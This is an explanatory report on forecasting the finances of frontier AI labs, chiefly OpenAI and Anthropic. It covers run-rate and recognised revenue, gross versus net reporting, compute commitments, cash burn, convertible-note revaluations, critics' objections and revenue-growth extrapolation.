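# Financial forecasts for frontier AI labs: projecting revenue, compute spending and cash burn, and testing the projections

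## What frontier AI labs sell, what they spend and who forecasts it

A frontier AI lab is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models and sells access to them. The two largest independent labs are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined annualized revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Both labs have also committed to buying more computing capacity than their current sales could pay for. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports from the company's share-sale filing that its purchase commitments and leases came to about $895.4 billion by early November. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion. Forecasters try to work out whether and when the labs' sales will cover their costs, and who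 will fund the shortfall until then.

### What a lab sells

*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), describes the two services that bring in most of the labs' revenue. One is metered access, in which a company's software sends requests to the model and the lab charges per million tokens. A token is a piece of text roughly the size of a word. The other is the subscription, a monthly or yearly fee per user, which consumers pay for themselves and employers pay for each staff member's "seat". Some labs also license their models, as OpenAI has done with Microsoft, and OpenAI also sells advertising.

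The revenue mix matters to forecasters because the streams respond differently to use. Metered revenue rises and falls with use, but subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee, so heavier use by them raises the lab's costs without raising its income. OpenAI serves around a billion people, while Anthropic focuses more on business customers. According to Rijo, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026, and about 250 of them brought in over $10 million each.

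Two pairs of terms cause most of the confusion about how large these sales are. The first pair is *recognised revenue*, which is what a company has earned in a period under accounting rules, and *run-rate revenue*, or annualised revenue, which is a recent month's or quarter's revenue scaled up to a full year. The two can be far apart when a company is growing this fast. Anthropic ended 2025 with a run-rate of about $9 billion, but its recognised revenue for that year was nearer $4.5 billion, because it earned much less in most months than in the last one. There is also no standard way to calculate a run-rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) describes OpenAI's as income from active subscriptions plus a projection of a year's usage from recent data. *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing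 debut* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to explain its method.

The other pair is *gross and net reporting*, which applies when a reseller, usually a cloud company, sells the lab's model to its own customers. Suppose a customer pays $100, the cloud company keeps $20, and the lab spends $40 on running the model. Under gross reporting the lab records $100 of revenue and $60 of costs. Under net reporting it records $80 and $40. The profit is $40 either way, but gross reporting makes revenue a quarter larger and the profit margin 40% instead of 50%. Anthropic reports such sales gross and OpenAI reports them net, as You and Bye point out, so comparing their reported revenue directly overstates Anthropic's relative to OpenAI's.

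### What a lab buys

*Compute* is the computing capacity a lab uses to train and run its models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Forecasters often measure it by the electrical power of the data centres, in *gigawatts* (GW). OpenAI's capacity grew from about 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). That much power would supply roughly 1.5 million average American homes.

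A lab uses compute in two ways. *Inference* means running a finished model to answer users' requests, and its cost rises with sales. *R&D compute* is used to run experiments and train new models. A lab chooses how much R&D compute to buy and pays for it before the resulting model earns anything. OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between the two.

Labs also spend money on staff, sales and marketing, and their partners' shares of revenue. A change in a partnership's terms can abruptly alter a lab's accounts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, OpenAI received 20% of what Microsoft earned from hosting OpenAI products until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and it has received none of it since.

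For a sense of proportion, Epoch AI, an independent research group, pieced together Anthropic's 2025 spending from press reports that predate the company's own filing:

| Anthropic, 2025 (estimates) | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.5 |
| Inference | 2.7 |
| R&D compute | 4.1 |
| Staff and everything else | 2.9 |
| Revenue minus these costs | −5.2 |

*Gross margin* is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for a lab is mostly inference. Here it is (4.5 − 2.7) / 4.5, or 40%. On these estimates, Anthropic earned money on each sale but lost it on developing the next model. People who disagree about whether a lab's business is sound or ruinous are sometimes using these same numbers, with one side looking at gross margin and the other also counting development costs.

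Much of the future spending is already under contract. A *compute commitment* is a contract to buy or lease future capacity, some of which the lab must pay for whether or not it uses it. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted seven such Anthropic contracts totaling $630 billion, of which 70%, about $441 billion, was non-cancellable. Labs sign these contracts partly because capacity at short notice is expensive. Anthropic used $5.0 billion of short-term compute in the third quarter of 2026, which it said cost "significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year deals.

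### From revenue to the funding gap

Every projection in this field, however elaborate, fills in the terms of one identity:

**Free cash flow = revenue − inference − R&D compute − other running costs − capital spending ± adjustments for the timing of payments**

*Free cash flow* is cash from operations minus capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips. *Cash burn* is negative free cash flow over a period. The identity includes only cash costs, so it leaves out shares that a lab gives its staff, although accountants treat them as an expense. When a lab owns its compute, the purchase price belongs under capital spending, and also charging the machines' gradual loss of value to inference would count their cost twice. This is starting to matter in practice because Anthropic, which until now has rented almost all its compute, has begun to buy chips for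 some sites.

The timing term can be the largest item in a lab's cash burn. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* quotes a report that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion in 2024, more than half of it on a single payment for access to data centres. When a lab pays in advance, its burn is higher that year and lower later. Advance payments from customers have the opposite effect.

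The usual measures of profit gave very different results for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. Its net loss was $80.7 billion, nearly all of it from a change in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares. Its *operating loss*, which is revenue minus all running costs, before interest and changes in the value of financial instruments, was $693 million. Tully reports $3.93 billion of cash from operations and $482 million of capital spending, which leaves positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion. Roughly $2.3 billion of the gap between the operating loss and cash from operations comes from charges, such as share-based pay, that Anthropic excludes from its adjusted results. The rest, also about $2.3 billion, must come from payment timing and from items outside operations, such as interest on its cash.

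The *funding gap* is the money a lab must still raise:

**Funding gap = cumulative cash burn − cash in hand**

A lab with $50 billion in the bank that expects to burn $30 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion before its cash flow turns positive has a funding gap of $40 billion. Commentators often confuse this gap with compute commitments. The $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend on compute falls due over about two decades, and revenue from future customers will cover some of it. Forecasts differ on how much.

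Cash burn is the difference between two large numbers, spending and revenue, so a modest percentage error in either can cause a large one in burn. OpenAI expects revenue of about $105 billion and a burn of $40 billion in 2027, according to figures from the technology news site The Information, relayed by Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. If revenue came in 10% lower and costs stayed the same, the burn would be about $50 billion, a quarter more. OpenAI has made a larger change to its forecast for 2026, where its $45 billion burn estimate is about 80% above its earlier one, which must therefore have been near $25 billion. These two estimates are *vintages*, or dated versions, of the same forecast, and because vintages can differ this much, a forecast quoted without its date is nearly useless here.

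Some analysts use a *reverse valuation*, which starts from a company's price, such as the $1.5 trillion at which Anthropic listed in November 2026, and solves for the revenue and margins that would justify that price.

### Who makes the forecasts

Labs have the best information for projecting their own finances, but also the clearest motive to skew the projections. A company raising money wants investors to see fast growth and a manageable cash burn, and it picks its comparisons accordingly. OpenAI has told investors about its lead over Anthropic in compute, taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier said that some rivals were "YOLO-ing", or gambling recklessly on capacity. But labs also need forecasts for their own use because they must order compute years ahead, and an inflated forecast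 then costs them money. Taekim thinks Anthropic ordered too little. The expensive short-term capacity it rented in the third quarter is consistent with that, though the cost of ordering too much would show up only if demand faltered.

Banks make forecasts as underwriters and as lenders, and their interests differ between the two roles. Underwriters buy a company's shares at a discount and resell them to the public, so a larger sale earns them more. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus required before a US listing, lists 22 underwriters. As lenders, banks gain nothing from spectacular growth and care mainly about whether the borrower can pay in a bad year.

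Private-market analysts sell their judgement to investors who cannot see a company's books. PitchBook (2026) gave Anthropic's governance a score of 8.0 before the prospectus appeared, and warned that the filing could move that score to anywhere from 5.5 to 8.5.

Independent researchers such as Epoch AI have no shares to sell and mostly want to know how fast AI is advancing. Revenue matters to You and Bye because it is evidence of how useful the models have become and because it funds the compute that produces better ones. These researchers usually forecast by extrapolating trends, and they acknowledge the method's weakness. When Epoch AI projected in early 2026 that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI in revenue by the middle of the year, it called such extrapolation "an aggressive way to forecast revenues".

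Journalists supply much of the data for these forecasts. The Information, the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal regularly obtain investor presentations and internal targets, and the writer Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public. People who leak figures have their own motives, and Forlini cautions that leaked figures often rest on non-standard measures. Several forecasts may also agree because they all rely on the same document. Epoch AI, for example, relied on The Information for its estimate of Anthropic's 2025 costs and for its evidence that both labs expected slower growth in 2026.

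### What the sceptics doubt

Scepticism about the labs' finances comes in three kinds, and a person can hold any one of them without the others.

Some doubt the reported figures. Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, compared Anthropic's reported finances with billing data from Amazon's cloud service, on which he says the company spent $1.35 billion in 2024 and $2.66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Some investors have a milder concern about OpenAI's use of annualised revenue. Anthropic's prospectus has removed much of the doubt about its figures, but OpenAI is still private and publishes no regular results.

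Others accept the figures but doubt future demand or margins. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts the company's fixed obligations with its customers' freedom to leave at any time. Price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The analyst Rolfes argues in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* that revenue can still grow as prices fall if usage rises faster than the price per token declines. So far it has grown, rising 47% in the third quarter. Accounts can't establish whether this will continue, and Azhar (2026), who admires the business, finds no answer in the filing to whether growth can pay for the compute Anthropic has committed to buy (*Anthropic’s S-1 in seven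 charts*).

The remaining doubt is whether anyone will provide the money in the meantime. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a case in which outside companies raised nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centres, relying on payments that Anthropic had promised. They raised much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. This is good evidence that lenders were willing, but Google and the chipmaker Broadcom had agreed to absorb part of the losses on most of the debt, so the lenders were largely relying on those two companies' credit.

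### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI lab compete with OpenAI and Anthropic, but an outsider can hardly forecast them by the same method. Carpinelli and colleagues note that the labs' parent companies do not disclose the labs' revenue or profit. DeepMind's compute is also hard to estimate, because Google divides its machines among DeepMind, cloud customers and its other AI products and does not publish the split. Epoch AI's 90% range for DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 is about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents (the H100 is a standard Nvidia AI chip), compared with 1.25 to 2.2 million for OpenAI. The funding gap is also not a meaningful measure for such a lab, because it spends what its parent allots it.

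### Where the two labs stood in early December 2026

OpenAI's run-rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Its operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. It was struggling to close a $20 billion funding round at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, though a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. Anthropic's operating loss for the same quarter was $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion, counted gross. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and raised at least $81 billion more when it listed in November. Reports of its value since the listing conflict. Dina, citing the Financial Times on 2 December, gives $1.4 trillion, which would put the shares below their listing price. Two days later, Forlini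 reported that they were 45% above it.

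## Establishing a lab's current revenue and losses

A projection applies assumed growth to a lab's current revenue and costs, so an error in the starting figures grows with the forecast. In the autumn of 2026, two figures were circulating for OpenAI's run-rate revenue, $50 billion and $70 billion. If a forecaster expects revenue to double within a year while costs reach $120 billion, the lower figure gives a $20 billion loss and the higher one a $20 billion profit. PitchBook had the same problem with Anthropic before the prospectus appeared, because its margin estimates depended on a revenue mix the company had not yet disclosed, and "each gap compounds into the next".

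### Run-rate and recognised revenue

A growing lab's run-rate is higher than its recognised revenue for the past year, because the run-rate annualises the latest month and the lab was smaller in earlier months. If a lab's monthly revenue grows by 10% a month and reaches R in December, its December run-rate is 12R. November brought in R/1.1, October R/1.1², and so on back to January, for a total of about 7.5R over the calendar year. The run-rate is therefore about 1.6 times that year's revenue. If growth continues at the same pace, the next year's revenue will be almost twice the run-rate.

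| Monthly growth | December run-rate ÷ that year's revenue | Next year's revenue ÷ December run-rate, if growth continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 2.3 | 4.0 |

Anthropic's run-rate at the end of 2025 was twice its revenue for the year, which corresponds to growth of about 16% a month. OpenAI's revenue about doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second. *OpenAI's First Half Results* (Palazzolo, Efrati and Weinberg) reported $4.3 billion for the first six months, and the audited total for the year was $13.07 billion.

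The run-rate is a better starting point for projecting next year than last year's total, which is already out of date. But it is also easier to distort, since an unusual order that adds $100 million to one month adds $1.2 billion to a run-rate based on that month. Recognised revenue follows stricter rules. When a customer pays in advance for usage, the lab records revenue only as the usage happens, so customers' activity affects when Anthropic can record its sales, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026).

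An outsider can check a run-rate by multiplying a quarter's recognised revenue by four, which gives roughly the run-rate at the middle of the quarter. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported that Anthropic's run-rate was $47 billion in May 2026. Months later, Anthropic disclosed revenue of $11.6 billion for April to June, or $46.4 billion a year, which closely matches the reported run-rate.

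OpenAI's $50 billion run-rate is also consistent with its quarterly revenue. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion, up from $6.7 billion in the second quarter, and a run-rate of roughly $50 billion at the end of September. Third-quarter revenue annualizes to only $40 billion, but revenue was growing by about 14% a month between the two quarters. Six weeks of growth at that pace, from the middle of the third quarter to its end, would bring the annualized figure to about $49 billion.

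A second check uses the full year. OpenAI earned $5.7 billion in revenue in the first quarter, according to press figures collected in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, and Dina reports that it expects about $35 billion for 2026. That leaves about $12.6 billion for the fourth quarter, again an annual rate of about $50 billion. All these numbers come from OpenAI's own communications with investors, so their agreement shows only that they are consistent with each other. It would take an audit to confirm that they are right.

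### Sales through cloud providers

Whether a lab reports revenue gross or net depends on its role in the sale. The *principal* controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product, so it counts the whole price as revenue. An *agent* only helps someone else make the sale, so it counts just its own share. In Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), the accounting professor Francine McKenna says Anthropic regards itself as the principal when a cloud company sells Claude. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the principal for sales through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. US accounting rules permit both positions.

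Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* estimates that OpenAI records about 20 cents of each dollar a customer spends through a cloud partner. That figure may be outdated, because it matches the share of Azure sales that Microsoft stopped paying in April 2026.

Putting Anthropic on OpenAI's basis means subtracting what the cloud companies keep, which Anthropic records as a sales and marketing cost:

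**Net revenue = gross revenue × (1 − fraction of sales made through clouds × fraction of the price the clouds keep)**

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40% of Anthropic's sales went through cloud providers that kept 20% of the price. Subtracting their share would reduce Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to $15.6 billion. It would fall to OpenAI's $10 billion only if cloud providers kept 41% of all Anthropic's sales, including its direct sales. Anthropic's lead in net revenue is therefore very unlikely to be an accounting effect.

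Restating OpenAI's revenue on Anthropic's basis makes a much larger difference, because Microsoft keeps most or all of what customers pay it for OpenAI's models. This adjustment reportedly produced the $70 billion run-rate that several outlets published in September 2026. In October, the Financial Times reported that documents for OpenAI's backers put the figure near $50 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* described the lower figure as $20 billion less than investors "had been led to believe". *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) gives a less alarming account, citing sources who said that investors had wanted a number comparable with Anthropic's and that the $70 billion was an attempt to "gross up" OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method.

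The third-quarter results partly support Mills's account. Revenue of $10 billion fits a net run-rate of $50 billion, so there is no sign that OpenAI lost $20 billion of business between September and October. It is harder to tell whether $20 billion was the right amount to add. For it to be right, partners' sales must have been running at $20 billion a year if OpenAI counts none of them, or $25 billion if it counts 20%.

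OpenAI's audited accounts show that Microsoft paid it $303 million in 2025. If that was a 20% share of sales, those sales were about $1.5 billion, and they would have had to grow more than tenfold by September 2026 for the explanation to hold. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the payment may have been net of money OpenAI owed Microsoft, and OpenAI may have added other resellers. But the explanation remains unproven until OpenAI discloses what its partners sell.

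If the $70 billion is right, the two labs had similar gross revenue. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, and its rate at the end of September was presumably somewhat higher. OpenAI's own accounts don't count the partners' $20 billion share as a cost, so a forecaster who uses the gross figure must add that share to OpenAI's costs or overstate its profit by the same amount.

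### Anthropic's filed results

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, showed $16.3 billion of revenue for the first half of the year, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. The filing left out the third quarter, but Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) added unaudited figures for it a week later. Revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $17.0 billion in the third. The company made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but lost $693 million over the half-year, so it must have lost about $1.7 billion in the first quarter. It lost $567 million in the third.

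Some of the evidence for 2025 is indirect and comes from later disclosures, which fit Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's revenue and loss for that year. Nolan reports revenue of $1.4 billion for the third quarter of 2025, which is plausible for a fast-growing company with $4.5 billion in revenue that year. Dina relays the Financial Times's finding that OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 alone, about $13.5 billion, was larger than all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used up only about $10 billion in its history.

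Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating margin, which was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. The adjustment excludes share-based pay and the cost of matching employees' charitable donations. Adjusted operating profit was therefore about $2.2 billion in the second quarter and $2.5 billion in the third, and the excluded charges were about $1.2 billion and $3.1 billion. Donation matching made up $2 billion of the third-quarter amount, according to Nolan.

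The rise in excluded charges explains the third-quarter loss better than expensive short-term compute, which Anthropic, and Rijo in the headline, gave as the main cause. The charges rose by about $1.9 billion between the two quarters, while the operating result worsened by $1.5 billion. Without that rise, Anthropic would have made an operating profit in the third quarter as well. Compute costs do explain the fall in the adjusted margin, which is probably more important for a forecaster because Anthropic will continue to need compute, while a large donation charge may not recur.

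Even the adjusted margin was uncertain for a few days. Mowshowitz, citing Bloomberg, gave preliminary third-quarter figures of $16.8 billion in revenue and an 11% margin, or about $1.8 billion of adjusted profit. The amendment five days later implied an adjusted profit nearly 40% higher.

### Why Anthropic's net loss was $104 billion

In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.3 billion and a net loss of $104.0 billion. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, attributes $94.3 billion of the net loss to changes in fair value, mostly of convertible notes.

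A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion through a note that converts into a fixed number of shares, currently worth $1 billion. If the share price doubles, the note is worth about $2 billion. A company that carries the note at fair value records the extra $1 billion as a loss, even though no cash has left the company. Once the note converts, the debt is gone and the company stops recording these losses.

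A few holdings like Amazon's are enough to produce a loss of this size. Fortune (2026), citing an Amazon filing, reports that Amazon held $42.2 billion of Anthropic's convertible notes, valued using Anthropic's $380 billion valuation in February. By early June the valuation was $965 billion. If the notes had risen in proportion, they would have gained about $65 billion. The true gain was probably smaller, because Anthropic also issued new shares.

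Projections of costs and cash should therefore leave out the charge. The notes still matter to shareholders, because investors who convert them get more of the company than the same money would buy at today's price. A valuation has to include those investors' shares.

### OpenAI's audited accounts and recent losses

In June 2026, Zitron published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. OpenAI did not publish the figures itself, but the Financial Times independently verified the documents, which makes the figures the best public evidence on the company's finances.

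| OpenAI, $ billion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 |
| Operating loss | 8.78 | 20.92 |

Reports of OpenAI's 2025 loss range from $20.9 billion to $60.4 billion, and all of them can be correct because they use different measures of loss. The operating loss was $20.92 billion. Revaluing convertible interests and warrants (rights to buy shares at a set price) around the time OpenAI became a for-profit company added $41.55 billion. Interest and smaller items reduced the total by about $2.1 billion, leaving a net loss of $60.35 billion. Of that, $21.82 billion is attributed to "noncontrolling" owners and $38.53 billion to OpenAI itself. Revaluing notes similarly added to Anthropic's loss a year later.

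Zitron wrote that the meaning of this last step was unclear, and Cape Fear Advisors' *OpenAI, adding it up* agreed that the documents show the step's effect without explaining it. Lines of this kind normally divide a loss among the owners of a group's companies without changing the total. A forecaster can start from the operating loss without settling the question.

The accounts also show how closely OpenAI's finances are tied to its investors. OpenAI paid Microsoft $17.2 billion in 2025, about half of its total costs. SoftBank paid OpenAI $867 million and Microsoft paid it $303 million, together 9% of its revenue. A cautious forecaster might exclude that 9% because investors have reasons to buy that other customers lack, which would still leave $11.9 billion in revenue.

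OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $10.1 billion in the second, according to investor documents seen by the Wall Street Journal. That figure excludes $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese news report on the Journal's story. Adding it back gives $13.5 billion, the operating loss that the Financial Times reported, so much of the apparent disagreement in the coverage came from different definitions of the loss.

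| Third quarter of 2026, $ billion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 17.0 (gross) | 10.0 (net) |
| Adjusted operating profit or loss | +2.5 | −10.9 |
| Charges left out of the adjusted figure | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Operating loss | −0.6 | −13.5 |

The gap between Anthropic's and OpenAI's results is about $13 billion, whether both are measured on an adjusted basis or both on a full operating basis. Comparing Anthropic's adjusted profit with OpenAI's full operating loss would overstate the gap at $16 billion, and the reverse mismatch would understate it at about $10 billion.

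### Inferring results from partners' filings

Before these documents appeared, outsiders had to work out the labs' results from the accounts of listed companies that invest in them or sell to them. A company with a large minority stake in another often has to record its share of the other's profit or loss. Dividing the recorded amount by the stake gives an estimate of the total:

**Lab's loss ≈ loss recorded by the investor ÷ the investor's stake**

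Heise's *Microsoft quarterly report reveals double-digit billion loss at OpenAI* used Microsoft's 27% stake to estimate that OpenAI lost up to $12.1 billion in the third quarter of 2025. This estimate implies a charge of about $3.3 billion in Microsoft's accounts. Cafetech's *Les pertes abyssales d'OpenAI*, a French newsletter article, put the loss above $12.5 billion.

The estimate depends on the size of Microsoft's stake. OpenAI changed its ownership structure in 2025, and if Microsoft's share of the quarter's losses had been 33%, the same charge would imply a total loss of $9.9 billion. A larger problem is that an investor's share of losses normally includes the lab's revaluation charges as well as its operating costs. Cafetech called the loss the heaviest ever recorded by an American company, apart from "accounting" losses such as write-downs. That comparison is doubtful, because OpenAI's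 audited accounts show an operating loss of $20.9 billion for all of 2025, and a $12 billion operating loss in one quarter would have been well over half of that. The accounts also show $41.55 billion of revaluation charges for the year, some of which probably fell in that quarter. Estimates from Microsoft's filings were therefore useful evidence that OpenAI's net losses were large, but not a reliable measure of its spending.

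Outsiders can learn even less about Anthropic's operations from Amazon's filings. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* quotes a filing in which Amazon raised the value of its stake by $50.5 billion. The increase reflects the price investors were willing to pay for Anthropic and would have been the same whether the company made or lost money that quarter.

Suppliers' filings can show some of a lab's costs. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* notes that Anthropic's compute deals with Google and Amazon, the two largest it identifies, appear in those companies' filings only within broader items. A smaller deal with SpaceX is visible because SpaceX's prospectus lists it at $1.25 billion a month. Adding up the named contracts therefore gives only a minimum for the lab's compute costs, possibly one well below the actual total.

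### Zitron's objections and the replies

Zitron calls OpenAI's financial condition "deeply concerning" and doubts that the company has a way to become profitable. His headline claim that losses rose nearly eightfold in 2025 is based on the net loss attributable to OpenAI, which rose from $5.09 billion in 2024 to $38.53 billion in 2025. Much of that increase came from the revaluation. The operating loss rose 2.4-fold while revenue rose 3.5-fold, so the operating loss per dollar of revenue fell from $2.37 to $1.60. By the third quarter of 2026 it was $1.35, including share-based pay.

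A falling loss per dollar of revenue only partly answers Zitron's objection, because OpenAI has to fund the total loss. It lost almost two-thirds as much in the third quarter of 2026 as in all of 2025. Zitron's report also corrected a much lower figure for 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that November that OpenAI expected to spend about $22 billion in the year and lose $9 billion on $13 billion of sales. The revenue forecast was almost exactly right, but audited costs were $34 billion. Part of the difference may be share-based pay and other non-cash items that the earlier figure left out. Even so, a projection that used $9 billion as the operating loss would have started with less than half the true amount.

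His evidence on Anthropic was weaker. He says the company spent $2.66 billion on Amazon's cloud in the first nine months of 2025. That was a lot for its size at the time, but it is well within the $6.8 billion that Epoch AI estimates Anthropic spent on compute that year across all its suppliers. The billing data showed that Anthropic's costs were high, which its supporters did not dispute, but gave little reason to think its revenue was false. Anthropic's run-rate later matched its reported revenue, which is evidence that the revenue was real.

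Whether adjusted profit should leave out share-based pay depends partly on what the figure is for. Mills advises readers to be wary of a lab's claims of "profit" until they come with full financial statements, because such claims often leave out this pay. The usual reply is that paying staff in shares uses no cash. That is a good reason to leave it out when projecting how much money a lab must raise, but a poor one for shareholders, who own a smaller part of the company each time it issues shares to staff.

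Anthropic's defenders can be selective too. Mowshowitz writes that the company "is profitable", citing its positive cash flow in the first half of 2026, but it had an operating loss in those six months and was profitable only on cash and on its own adjusted measure. He rightly dismisses the net loss for that period as a revaluation of notes. He also rejects the suggestion that Anthropic was hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out of the October filing, since 26 days was too short to prepare them to the required standard. The amendment a few days later supported his view.

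## Projecting revenue

OpenAI and Anthropic have both given investors long-range revenue targets. In a July 2026 presentation, OpenAI projected revenue of $36 billion for 2026 and $350 billion for 2030, which implies growth of about 77% a year. Its February forecast had put 2030 revenue above $280 billion (Ghaffary, *OpenAI forecasts its revenue will top $280 billion in 2030*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on revenue* (Reuters, in The Express Tribune, 2026) cites two people familiar with Anthropic's finances who say the company expects roughly $190–200 billion in 2028.

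If Anthropic's revenue is about $54 billion in 2026, it would have to grow about 90% a year to reach the company's target of $195 billion in 2028. Anthropic had $33.2 billion of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Sacra's *Anthropic* estimates that its run-rate reached $80 billion at the end of October. Fourth-quarter revenue of about $21 billion would fit that estimate and bring the year's total to about $54 billion.

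Large companies have not grown like this before. Epoch AI's *OpenAI is projecting unprecedented revenue growth* found no company that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion of annual revenue in three years. Tesla and Meta, the fastest American companies to make that increase, took seven years, according to The Decoder's account of the research, and Google took ten. Battelle (2025) compared OpenAI with Google and Facebook over the five years that began just before each of those two went public, when both had much less revenue than the labs have now.

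| | Revenue, $ billion | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Google, five years from 2003 | 1.5 → 21 | just over 70% |
| Facebook, five years from the year before its listing | 3.7 → 26 | 48% |
| Tesla and Meta, seven years | 10 → 100 | 39% |
| OpenAI, 2025–2030 (February target) | 13 → 280 | 85% |
| OpenAI, 2026–2030 (July target) | 36 → 350 | 77% |
| Anthropic, 2026–2028 | about 54 → 195 | 90% |

How much weight these precedents deserve is unclear. Epoch AI found only seven American companies in fifty years that made the climb within a decade, which is a small sample, and Anthropic has already outpaced them by growing from $4.6 billion to perhaps $54 billion in one year. But fast early growth is weak evidence that a company will keep growing fast. Of the four fast-growing companies that Epoch AI compared with OpenAI, only Google went on to reach $100 billion, and the others had yet to pass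 $40 billion.

### Extending the growth trend

To make the simplest projection, forecasters fit a growth rate to a lab's past run-rates and then assume how quickly that rate will fall. Epoch AI's *OpenAI’s revenue has been growing 3x a year since 2024* (2025), for example, compares a model with a constant growth rate to one in which the rate changes once, using a statistical criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra complexity. It estimates OpenAI's growth at 3.2 times a year, from $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025.

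Forecasters don't expect a company to triple its revenue every year until 2030, so they need a rule for how quickly growth will slow. A common-sense rule is to assume that each year's growth rate is a fixed fraction of the previous year's. If OpenAI's revenue reaches $36 billion in 2026, it will have grown by about 175% that year. If that fraction is 70%, revenue will then grow by 123% in 2027 and 86% in 2028.

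| Share of the growth rate kept each year | Growth in 2027 | OpenAI's revenue in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | $131 billion |
| 60% | 105% | $203 billion |
| 70% | 123% | $338 billion |
| 80% | 140% | $596 billion |

To reach its July target, OpenAI would therefore have to keep slightly more than 70% of its growth rate each year. That isn't absurd, since its plan from the autumn of 2025 had revenue multiplying by 2.3 in 2026, 2 in 2027 and 1.6 in 2028, which means keeping 77% of the growth rate in 2027 and 60% in 2028. But a forecaster who expects 60% each year would project revenue not much more than half the target, and past revenue gives little help in choosing between the two rates.

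The method needs few inputs and anyone can check it, but a slowdown is hard to recognise while it is happening. Early in 2026, Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's revenue growth had slowed from tenfold a year to a rate of sevenfold a year since July 2025. This might have been the start of a long deceleration, but You and Bye report that Anthropic more than tripled its run-rate in the first quarter of 2026.

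Growth slowed more sharply that summer. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter to the second and by 47% from the second to the third, according to Nolan. *Investors Disturbed by Anthropic's Financial Data* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus responded to the third-quarter figure by posting a headline about the $190–200 billion and writing "They ain't gonna come close".

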